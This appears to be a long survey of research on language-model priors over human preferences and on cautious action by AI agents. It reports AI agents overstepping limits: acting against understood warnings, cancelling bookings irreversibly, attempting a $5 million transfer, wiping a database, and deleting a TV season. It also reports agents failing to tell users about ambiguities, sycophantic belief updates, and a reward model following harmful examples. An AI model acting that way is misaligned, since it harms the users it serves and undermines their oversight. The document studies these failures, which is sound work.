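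Suppose the movement suggests raising the weight on avoiding cones by 2, the words suggest raising it by 1, and $\Lambda_i$ is 1. If the words are specific and $\sigma_i^2$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 1.09, close to what the words suggest. If the driver says only "be careful" and $\sigma_i^2$ is 10, it rises by 1.91, close to what the movement suggests. For lane position, which the driver didn't mention, $\Lambda_i$ might be 100. With the same movement, a $\sigma_i^2$ of 10 and no change inferred from the words, that weight rises by only 0.02.

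On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the full method, which combines language with physical corrections, had an error of 0.08 in its learned weights, compared with 0.59 for physical corrections alone. Using language only to select the relevant features gave an error of 0.30. A version that updated from the words alone usually did about as well as the full method in simulation, although its language model also received a description of the physical correction. In a test with 15 non-expert drivers, the full method had significantly lower error than either the words-only or the physical-only version. The drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond directly to any of the car's features, so the physical corrections mattered more.

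The drivers found QuickLAP significantly more understandable and collaborative than learning from physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. But its language models have no effect until somebody intervenes, so the car's first actions still depend on the weights it started with.

### Reward models steered by examples

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Its scoring criteria normally stay fixed after training. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, instead train a reward model to infer the relevant preferences from examples in its prompt, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They start from models trained only to predict text, to avoid preferences introduced by later training.

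For a new pair of answers, the network outputs the probability $\mu$ that people prefer the first and a number $\tau$ for the strength of the evidence. These define a Beta distribution with parameters $\mu\tau$ and $(1-\mu)\tau$. During training, a penalty discourages near-certain predictions from few examples by keeping this distribution close to a uniform prior. The penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. At the setting Hong and colleagues used for most tests, the best value of $\mu$ for a correctly labelled pair is 91.7% with one example and 99.4% with 16.

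The steerable reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the steerable model needed dozens of examples to match it. Its advantage is that it can adapt to different preferences. When Hong and colleagues mixed examples of opposite preferences in varying proportions, its choices followed the mixture more closely than a language model judge's did.

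The model also followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers, up to 89% of the time. Whoever supplies the first few examples therefore has much the same influence as a designer choosing a prior.

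## How well language-model priors match people

A language-model prior can be wrong about what people want on average, about how much people differ, or in how it changes with new evidence. Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. For example, a model can predict the average person well but learn almost nothing about the person it is helping.

### Average guesses

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compared language models with small surveys. They gave sixteen models a description of a population and a survey question, and asked what share of people would choose each answer. A model is worth

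$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

respondents, where $G$ is its mean squared error and $V$ is the average variance of one random person's answer. Its guesses are then as accurate, on average, as a survey of $r$ random people. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a survey of 23 people has a typical error of about ten percentage points, and a survey of 100 has an error of about five.

The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys. On 250 questions from polls that began after the models' training ended, they were worth 7 to 49. Claude Fable 5.2, a current frontier model, did best on the older surveys, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth fewer than 20 respondents.

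These figures are close to the 6 to 40 people that Arcanjo and colleagues' prior was worth. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the decision. Suppose 90% of people who own an old building want it cleared. A model worth 23 respondents would typically misjudge this share by about six points, so it could plausibly estimate 98%. An agent using that estimate would clear the building at once, though at 90% it would wait a year for perfect evidence. Errors also vary greatly between questions. For the best model, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half the squared error.

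Bang and colleagues found that the models mostly make the same mistakes, so asking several of them helps little, and agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. On the older surveys, all sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best one alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

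On other questions, models disagree widely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all older than the current frontier, for probabilities over 300 options, which were airports a traveller might fly to, restaurants or household products. Each model soon settled on much the same favourites when the researchers repeated a question. But for 20 descriptions of travellers, the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination only 30% of the time, and the 70-billion and 8-billion models agreed 5% of the time. Switching between models of very different sizes changed the answers more than changing the traveller's age or education did.

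Huang and colleagues' results show that a model can consistently give an answer that other models don't, but not which model is most accurate, because they didn't compare the answers with real choices. Bang and colleagues' results suggest how models can share errors and still disagree, since their weaker models tended to make the stronger ones' errors plus others. Choosing a model for its price or speed may therefore also affect whether the agent starts demolition.

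Adding real survey answers helps much more than adding models. In theory, pooling $n$ random respondents with a model worth $r$ respondents gives an estimate worth $n + r$ respondents. In Bang and colleagues' test, pooling made 20 interviews equivalent to 43. Putting real results from half of a survey into Claude Fable 5.2's prompt raised its worth on the other half from 31 respondents to about 50. For smaller groups, such as young people or supporters of one party, giving it the whole population's answer raised its worth from 27 respondents to 163.

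### Preferences that nearly everyone shares

An agent can avoid many of the worst outcomes without a precise estimate of what people want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks realistic uncertainty about what people want is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, since people obviously don't want this. Language models are trained on countless texts that take this for granted. Suppose a prior gives 99% probability to utility functions that rate such a catastrophe at −100 and 1% to utility functions that rate it at +100. The mean utility is still −98. This reasoning works only if the utility functions share common bounds.

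A language-model prior has an advantage over a simplicity prior, which gives a utility function and its opposite nearly equal weight. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, provides some experimental support. It reports that models trained to follow instructions are generally more accurate on questions where people agree.

Christiano's own doubts about value learning concern a different problem, whether an agent that interprets human behaviour would find the right utility function even with unlimited data. His point about catastrophes also doesn't extend to choices people disagree about, such as whether to keep an old building, because those require a prior with the right spread over utility functions.

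### The range of human views

Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *SimBench* found that base models are generally more accurate where opinions are diverse, the opposite of the result for instruction-tuned models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets*, call the loss of variety "distributional miscalibration". They cite evidence that each later stage of training reduces the diversity of a model's output, and that some models answer survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation. It therefore makes sense to build priors from base models too, as Hong and colleagues did with their steerable reward model.

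A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups while understating those within them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models on surveys from the United States and 63 countries. All four models are older than the current frontier. They reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, but none predicted individual answers from details such as age and education better than the strongest simple statistical method. On the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that method.

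The models relied too heavily on these details. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. An agent whose prior used the 67% figure would underestimate how much people with the same politics differ. Its prior for a person whose politics it knew would have only about 58% of the correct standard deviation. An agent that learned a few facts about a building's owner could therefore become too confident about her wishes.

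A model can match the overall spread of people's ratings and still misjudge particular cases. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 73 experts compared about 3,000 pairs of Python programs that did the same job in different styles, for example with many or few comments. Five models repeated the task, and all except GPT-5 mini, an older model, mostly chose the ends of the six-point scale, whereas the experts' ratings were more balanced. GPT-5 mini came closer to the experts' overall distribution but often disagreed with them about individual pairs. In a separate test of thirteen models, many preferred one style when it was described in words and the opposite style when they saw the code.

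People with unusual preferences are likely to lose most from these errors. Gârbacea's (2026) position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites evidence that models systematically mispredict minority preferences even when they predict the majority's well.

Models' own preferences are a poor substitute for predictions about people. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested the risk attitudes of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They kept the 29 that were capable and consistent enough to give meaningful results, including Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which are all older than the current frontier. These models were slightly more risk-averse than a sample of 547 people, and varied less. A designer who treated the 29 models' own choices as a sample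 of human preferences would get a prior that was too narrow.

Models often treated small gambles as arithmetic problems and chose the option with the highest expected payout. These choices didn't predict how risky the models' advice on real dilemmas would be, but their answers to a personality survey did.

### Why a narrow prior is dangerous

When an action is irreversible, a prior that is too narrow can do more damage than one with the wrong average. Suppose the value of clearing a building is normally distributed across owners, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. The agent can clear the building now, or wait a year and find out exactly what this owner wants. Waiting loses 1 but lets the agent keep the building if clearing it would do harm.

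| Prior | Expected value of clearing now | Expected value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: mean 5, standard deviation 15 | 5 | 7.8 | Wait |
| Wrong average: mean 10, standard deviation 15 | 10 | 11.3 | Wait |
| Too narrow: mean 5, standard deviation 3 | 5 | 4.1 | Clear at once |

The agent with the wrong average overestimates the benefit of clearing by a factor of two, but it waits, learns the truth and does no harm. The agent with the narrow prior has the right average, but it puts the chance that clearing would leave the owner worse off at 5% when it is really 37%, so it sees little point in waiting.

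A large enough error in the mean can also cause harm. The agent clears at once if its standard deviation is correct but its mean is above about 17, or if its mean is correct but its standard deviation is below about 7. The worst distortion that Chen and colleagues reported would reduce the standard deviation from 15 to about 9, so the agent would still wait. But if waiting lost 2 instead of 1, the agent would clear at once, even though waiting would still be better.

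A narrow prior also makes the agent respond less to evidence. In the earlier example, an owner's answer that she would lose 40 moves the agent's estimate to a loss of 17.5 with the accurate prior, and the same answer moves it to a loss of 15 with the wrong average. With the narrow prior, the estimate falls only to a gain of 3.3, so the agent still favors clearing the building. It would take four independent answers like this one to reverse that preference.

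### Learning from a person's choices

These calculations assume that the agent applies Bayes' rule. A separate program can do this, as in OPEN, Handa and colleagues' news recommender, but a language model updating by itself may not. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated travellers in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the 624 travellers differed in their preferences for these features. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

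The models were compared with a program that starts with equal probabilities for all possible preferences and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
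| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B improved the most of the eight models, but it only matched what the Bayesian program achieved after one round. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the test to 30 rounds. All eight are well behind the current frontier, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether models trained to reason in words would benefit from their method. Bang and colleagues' results with newer models are more encouraging, since Claude Fable 5.2 made good use of real survey answers in its prompt. But those answers came from a population, and inferring one person's preferences from a few choices is a different task.

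Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on examples of the Bayesian program's recommendations, a method they call Bayesian teaching. For comparison, they trained other copies on the flights the travellers chose. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was right 76% of the time with Bayesian teaching and 61% when trained on the travellers' choices. The Bayesian program's early guesses were often wrong but reasonable given the evidence it had, so training on them taught the model how to act while uncertain. Bayesian teaching also improved performance on other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which the model had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 37% to 66%.

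The results with 500 real people illustrate how a model can have a good prior without learning well. The untrained models did well after a single round, apparently because most people have predictable preferences, such as wanting cheaper flights, but they didn't improve with further rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes this as "assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". Such an assistant suits most travellers from the start, but someone who would gladly pay to avoid a stop could correct it five times without much effect. The models with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they outperformed the Bayesian program, which coped less well when people's choices contradicted their stated preferences.

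A model can also update too much, especially to agree with the person it is talking to. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a prior, the likelihood of some evidence and a posterior, then checked whether these fitted Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that an owner wants her building cleared, then learns that she has photographed it. If the model thinks she is three times as likely to do this if she wants to keep the building as if she wants it cleared, its posterior should be 75%. An answer of 85% would be too small an update, and 60% too large. With the gains and losses used earlier, an agent that can't wait for more evidence clears the building at 85% but keeps it at 75%.

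Atwell and colleagues then added an opinion from either the user or an unnamed third party to the question. The models tended to shift towards the user's opinion more than the evidence justified. This usually increased the error of models that already updated too much, but it could reduce the error of models that updated too little, because the user's opinion, rather than the evidence, moved them in the right direction. Training models to follow Bayes' rule reduced both the shift and the error.

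### Beliefs and choices inside a model

A trained model might recommend the right flights without estimating what the traveller wants. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models from Qiu and colleagues' experiment, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They asked whether the models represent probabilities over the traveller's preferences, which they call beliefs, and whether the models' recommendations follow from the expected utilities those beliefs imply.

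The researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to read the beliefs from the model's internal activity. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both trained versions, and were more accurate in the version with Bayesian teaching. The researchers then altered this activity to represent a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when Bayes' rule required it. Chance would score 50% on this test. The version with Bayesian teaching scored 77%, so its recommendations depended at least partly on its beliefs. The version trained on correct answers scored only 52%.

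Finally, the researchers calculated which flight had the highest expected utility under each version's beliefs. They compared both this flight and the model's own choice with the Bayesian program's recommendation.

| Training | Model's own choices that match the Bayesian program's | Choices calculated from its beliefs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teaching | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

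With Bayesian teaching, the model chooses almost as well as its beliefs allow, so closing most of the remaining gap would require better beliefs. It is still overconfident, because it puts more probability on its chosen flight than the Bayesian program does. The version trained on correct answers doesn't fully use its information about the traveller, so a designer who checked only that version's beliefs would expect better recommendations than it makes.

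## What language-model agents do when preferences are unstated

Companies now connect language models to tools that can delete files, cancel bookings and pay bills. Such an agent receives a short request, fills in the rest from what it assumes people want, and may act before anyone can correct it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit-card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the checking account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

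These agents are not explicit Bayesian value learners, and they may never calculate an expected utility. Tests can show how often they act when a request leaves something unstated and what makes them hold back, but can't reveal an agent's prior or prove that a value learner would make the same mistakes. The chatbot might have paid at once because it misjudged what the customer wanted, lacked information about the fees, or was uncertain but paid anyway. A better prior over utility functions would mainly help in the first case.

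### Knowing when not to act

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents can tell when to hold back. They generated 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as sending email and transferring money. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other changes a single detail so that the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. For example, a date is missing, two instructions contradict each other, or a file is tagged "do not delete". An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

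The researchers tested 17 models, all older than the current frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, while GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models were right in 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should hold back. An agent that weighed irreversible losses would be more reluctant to delete a file than to describe one, but the models refused or asked at nearly the same rate whether acting would change something (63%) or the task only called for a report (62%).

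The researchers also describe a traveller who asks agents to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancel first and then find no suitable replacement, which leaves the traveller without a flight. In one test task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Uncertainty about preferences is a poor reason to cancel a booking before checking for a replacement seat. Suppose that a successful rebooking is worth 10, being stranded is worth −40, and a suitable seat exists with probability 0.9. Cancelling first is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, whereas checking first and cancelling only if there is a seat is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Checking takes one search, so it is better under almost any plausible utility function, and it would satisfy even a rule that required all of them to agree. In the test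 task, the agents didn't need to search, because the request itself contained the contradiction.

Agents sometimes avoided harm only by luck. Three models tried to transfer \$5 million from a personal account, and failed only because the account held less than \$5,000.

### Wrong guesses about preferences

Some requests in Liu and colleagues' test used ambiguous words. "Finalize" could mean saving a draft or sending it, and "clear" could mean archiving messages or deleting them. In five such cases that the researchers examined closely, no model pointed out the ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the draft, which was the safer guess.

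Sikes and Sreedharan measured how well language models infer goals that a person hasn't stated. They used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which a person has two to six goals but tells the robot only some of them. The models saw the plan the person expected the robot to follow and had to name all the goals. That plan relied on false beliefs about the starting position. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, identified 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle, but found all of them without adding a false one in only 15% to 56% of puzzles.

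None of the models asked a question unprompted, but their instructions called for an answer and didn't invite questions. When the researchers told the models to ask questions, and had another language model answer as the person, scores improved greatly on some types of puzzle. These were fairly small open-weight models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well frontier models would guess.

Users can reveal a preference by giving a reason. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as deleting a folder called "Q3 Drafts", which contained one item. After a tool reported the item, a group of 27 models carried out such requests in 28% of runs if the user had added "It is empty", and in 67% if the user had given no reason. The reason suggests that the user wants the folder deleted only if nothing is in it. Without it, in most runs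 the models acted as if the user wanted the folder gone even with an item in it, which is true of only some users.

### Ignorance of the facts

An agent that knows what a user wants can still cancel the wrong booking. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, a user might ask an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations match that name. Cancelling is permanent, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often agents acted without asking. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest available in October 2026.

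| What the search returned | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

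The earlier models often acted even when a count showed that a second reservation existed. They rarely did so in runs where they opened the second record, but most of them opened it less than half the time. The three newest models always opened it and never cancelled either reservation, but they were no more cautious than the earlier models when the tool's output did not indicate that anything was missing.

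Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in that situation without asking. Let $w_1$ be a world with one matching reservation and $w_2$ a world with two. If every search the agent can make gives the same results with the same probabilities in both worlds, then

$$P(\text{act before asking} \mid w_1) = P(\text{act before asking} \mid w_2)$$

The agent's odds stay at their prior value no matter how often it searches. Telling the agent to be careful reduces its actions equally in both worlds, so it also asks unnecessary questions when a user has only one reservation.

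When the search did reveal the second record, a warning in the prompt cut the earlier models' rate of acting after a count from 54% to 9%. But the warning also made models less likely to act when only one reservation matched. With the warning, 16 of the 36 models acted in at most a quarter of those runs.

Changing the tool worked better in a simulated shop. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request, and the shop's search returned the wrong customer first. Thirteen earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the search to return no accounts until the user gave a matching street address. This prevented the error, and the 13 models completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and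 zip code. The simulated users knew their addresses and told the truth.

Similar mistakes have destroyed real data. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's database after mistaking the live system for a test one, and backups saved only part of it (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) identifies the programme as a Swedish reality competition. Hardly anybody would want either outcome, so the agents didn't need a precise model of their users' preferences to avoid it. News reports can't show how common such losses are.

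### Doubts that don't stop the agent

In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the reason to stop came up only while the agent was working, for example when a tool failed or a file contained a warning. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had received this information and carried on. In 23% it never found the information, and in 3% it acted before it could have seen it.

Some models acted against warnings they clearly understood, though an agent may also fail to understand that a warning matters. GPT-5.4 wrote that a document was confidential and embargoed, then analysed it for the user anyway. In another task, the user told GPT-5.5 not to cancel a trip unless a verification check succeeded. It ran the check five times, got an error each time and cancelled the trip.

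Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAYS BLOCK, STILL ACTS*, looked for an explanation inside three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote scenarios in which the rules forbade an action that the model could take. The models sometimes judged correctly that the action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives.

The models still had the relevant information when they chose. Chen and colleagues trained a probe to recognise forbidden actions from a model's internal activity while it was judging them, and the probe still worked fairly well on the model's activity while it was choosing. They then altered this activity in the way that pushed the model's judgement towards "block". This had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice as an equally large change aimed at the choice itself, so better judgement would do little to change what these models choose.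 The result may not carry over to agents completing whole tasks, because the study compared the probabilities that models gave to possible next actions. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a milder gap between judgement and choice in a model that didn't fully use its beliefs about a traveller.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) blame the incentives in training and testing for what they call compliance bias. During training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Many benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that verified it. An agent that pauses to check may run out of steps and score nothing.

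One proposal is for software outside the model to block an action if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if the user hasn't approved a major commitment. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised tasks usable.

Instructions to be careful can also help, depending on how cautious the model already is. Liu and colleagues told agents to check each request for problems and to refuse or ask if they found any. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too eager to act, rose from passing 40% of pairs to 63%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 51% because it refused many more tasks that it should have carried out. It became less willing to act but no better at telling which tasks it should carry out.

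### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Another approach bases an agent's freedom to act on whether somebody could undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
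| R2 | A further step, at a known and limited cost, leads to a result the user accepts as equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo the action or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

An action that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. This policy needs no prior over utility functions, but an action's class can still depend on preferences. For example, shredding a phone bill belongs in R2 only if the owner accepts a new copy. The classes also don't reflect how serious a loss is, so Waghmare and Sufi intend designers to use them alongside limits based on severity.

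Whether an action can be undone also depends on what happens afterwards. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased any changes someone else had made since. A more careful method removed the agent's edit and kept the later changes if they were in a different paragraph. If both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

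Waghmare and Sufi assigned classes to 536 tools, and their software followed the rules in all 738 checks. Those checks can't show the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the rules. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the assigned class for 75 and chose a higher one for 67.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see where their system would have paused for approval. Some runs included attacks that tried to hijack the agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and their system would have paused before all 29. A simpler rule that allowed reading but required approval for any change would have caught 18. Their system would have caught the other 11 only because it treats web browsing as a way to leak data. In ordinary runs, their system would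 have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. A replay can't show what users would have approved or what the agent would have done next, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their system reduces harm in practice.

The policy for R1 actions also relies on the agent to tell the user what it did. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a version of the reservation test in which they could undo a cancellation. Models that had previously held back acted more often, which is reasonable if they also report the problem. But 12 models acted after a count showed a second reservation, and 11 of them mentioned it to the user in at most half of those runs. A user who doesn't know about the second reservation has no reason to undo the cancellation. Even when cancelling was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it acted,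 but only after it had cancelled.

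## Cautious choice among candidate utilities

An agent can sort actions by reversibility without a prior over utility functions. If it has such a prior, it can also follow a conservative action rule, which gives up some expected utility to reduce the chance or size of harm. The old building is a convenient test for these rules. Clearing it has utility 10 under $U_1$ and −40 under $U_2$, and keeping it has utility 0 under both. An expected-utility maximiser that expects to learn nothing therefore clears it if the prior on $U_1$ is above 0.80.

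### Planning for the worst case

The simplest cautious rule ranks each action by the lowest utility that any candidate gives it:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_U U(a)$$

Clearing has a worst case of −40 and keeping has a worst case of 0, so the agent keeps the building. Its choice now depends only on which candidates have a probability above zero. An agent that gives $U_2$ a probability of one in a million acts the same as an agent that gives it 0.9. With a prior of 0.99 on $U_1$, keeping the building gives up 9.5 in expected utility.

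The rule also removes the incentive to learn. Waiting a year for perfect evidence is worth 9 under $U_1$ and 0 under $U_2$, so its worst case is 0, the same as never clearing. If the evidence is right only 80% of the time, following it is worth −8 under $U_2$, so the agent prefers to ignore it.

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined worst-case planning with inverse reward design, their method of treating a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. They assume that a designer tests a reward function in a training environment and tends to pick one that leads to good behaviour there. If $w$ is a possible set of true weights on features such as grass and dirt, and $\tilde w$ is the set the designer wrote down, the posterior is

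$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each feature that a robot following $\tilde w$ encounters in training, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. If the training environment has no lava, two candidates that differ only in their weight on lava make the designer's choice equally likely, so their odds stay at the prior whatever weight the designer gave lava.

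The robot samples weights from this posterior and picks the route with the best worst case across the sample. Sampling gives the prior some influence again, because the sample may by chance miss an unlikely candidate. If $U_2$ has a probability of 1% and the agent with the building draws 100 candidates, there is a 37% chance that none of them is $U_2$, in which case the agent clears the building.

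The researchers tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers. The written rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A robot that took these rewards literally often drove through lava, and the risk-averse robot did so much less. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because they sometimes mistook lava for the target. Taking the worst case at each step worked better than taking it over a whole route, because a sampled candidate then had to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain.

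The risk-averse robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. They suggest using the posterior to ask the designer further questions instead.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, did this by having the designer choose between small sets of reward functions. In their example, Alice tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks the right flight in training, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because none of her tests depended on them. The agent then offers her two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a \$6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an \$8 daytime flight. Her answer reveals a preference that the agent could not infer from her original reward function. With simulated designers, small sets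 led to lower regret in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. The test agent maximised the mean reward, so its safety depended on asking before it acted.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, restored caution to the agent's planning. The agent groups new environments into batches and asks about each batch. In the meantime, it ranks states by their mean reward minus $c$ times its variance. In simulations, $c = 1$ worked better than $c = 100$ and two versions of the worst-case rule. While the agent was unsure of the reward function, however, its safe routes earned much less than routes that maximised the mean. Some planners stayed near the starting point and ignored the goal, a failure called blindness to success.

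Clearing the building has a mean utility of $50p - 40$ and a variance of $2500p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prior on $U_1$. With $c = 1$, the agent clears only if $p$ is above about 0.996. But variance is in squared units, so dividing all the utilities by ten lowers the threshold to about 0.966. Rescaling every candidate by the same amount never changes an expected-utility maximiser's choice. The rule can also favour guaranteed harm, as Liampas points out. At $p = 0.9$, clearing scores 5 − 225 = −220, so an agent that could not keep the building would prefer a guaranteed loss of 200.

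### Choosing a reference point

Adding 100 to both of $U_2$'s values makes clearing worth 60 and keeping worth 100, which doesn't change an expected-utility maximiser's choice. A worst-case planner compares each action's lowest value, which is now 10 for clearing and 0 for keeping, both from $U_1$. It therefore clears the building, even if it is nearly certain that $U_2$ is right.

Utility functions have no natural zero, so a worst-case planner needs a reference point, an outcome that has the same value under every candidate utility function. The choice of reference point can determine which action the planner takes.

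| Reference point | Worst case of clearing | Worst case of keeping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping is worth 0 under both | −40 | 0 | Keep |
| Clearing is worth 0 under both | 0 | −10 | Clear |
| Keeping is worth 0 under $U_1$ and 100 under $U_2$ | 10 | 0 | Clear |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared three reference points. The first assigns zero utility to the robot's starting state, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second assigns zero utility to the mix of features the robot would have met in training. The third compares each route with the other routes available. The training mix worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

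Another remedy is to compare regrets instead of utilities. Clearing has a regret of 40 if $U_2$ is right, and keeping has a regret of 10 if $U_1$ is right. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret keeps the building, and adding 100 to $U_2$ doesn't change its choice. If it could, it would wait a year for perfect evidence, since waiting has a regret of at most 1. But its choice still depends on the units. If the designers divide $U_2$ by ten and the agent can't wait, clearing has a maximum regret of only 4, so the agent clears the building.

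### Acting only when the candidates agree

A worst-case planner that sets the value of doing nothing to zero takes an action only if no candidate rates it below doing nothing. An agreement rule applies a similar test without numbers. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, define it for cases where a person has stated some preferences but not all. Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of acceptable actions if the person's full preferences are $p$. The agent looks for actions in

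$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_{p} \Gamma(p)$$

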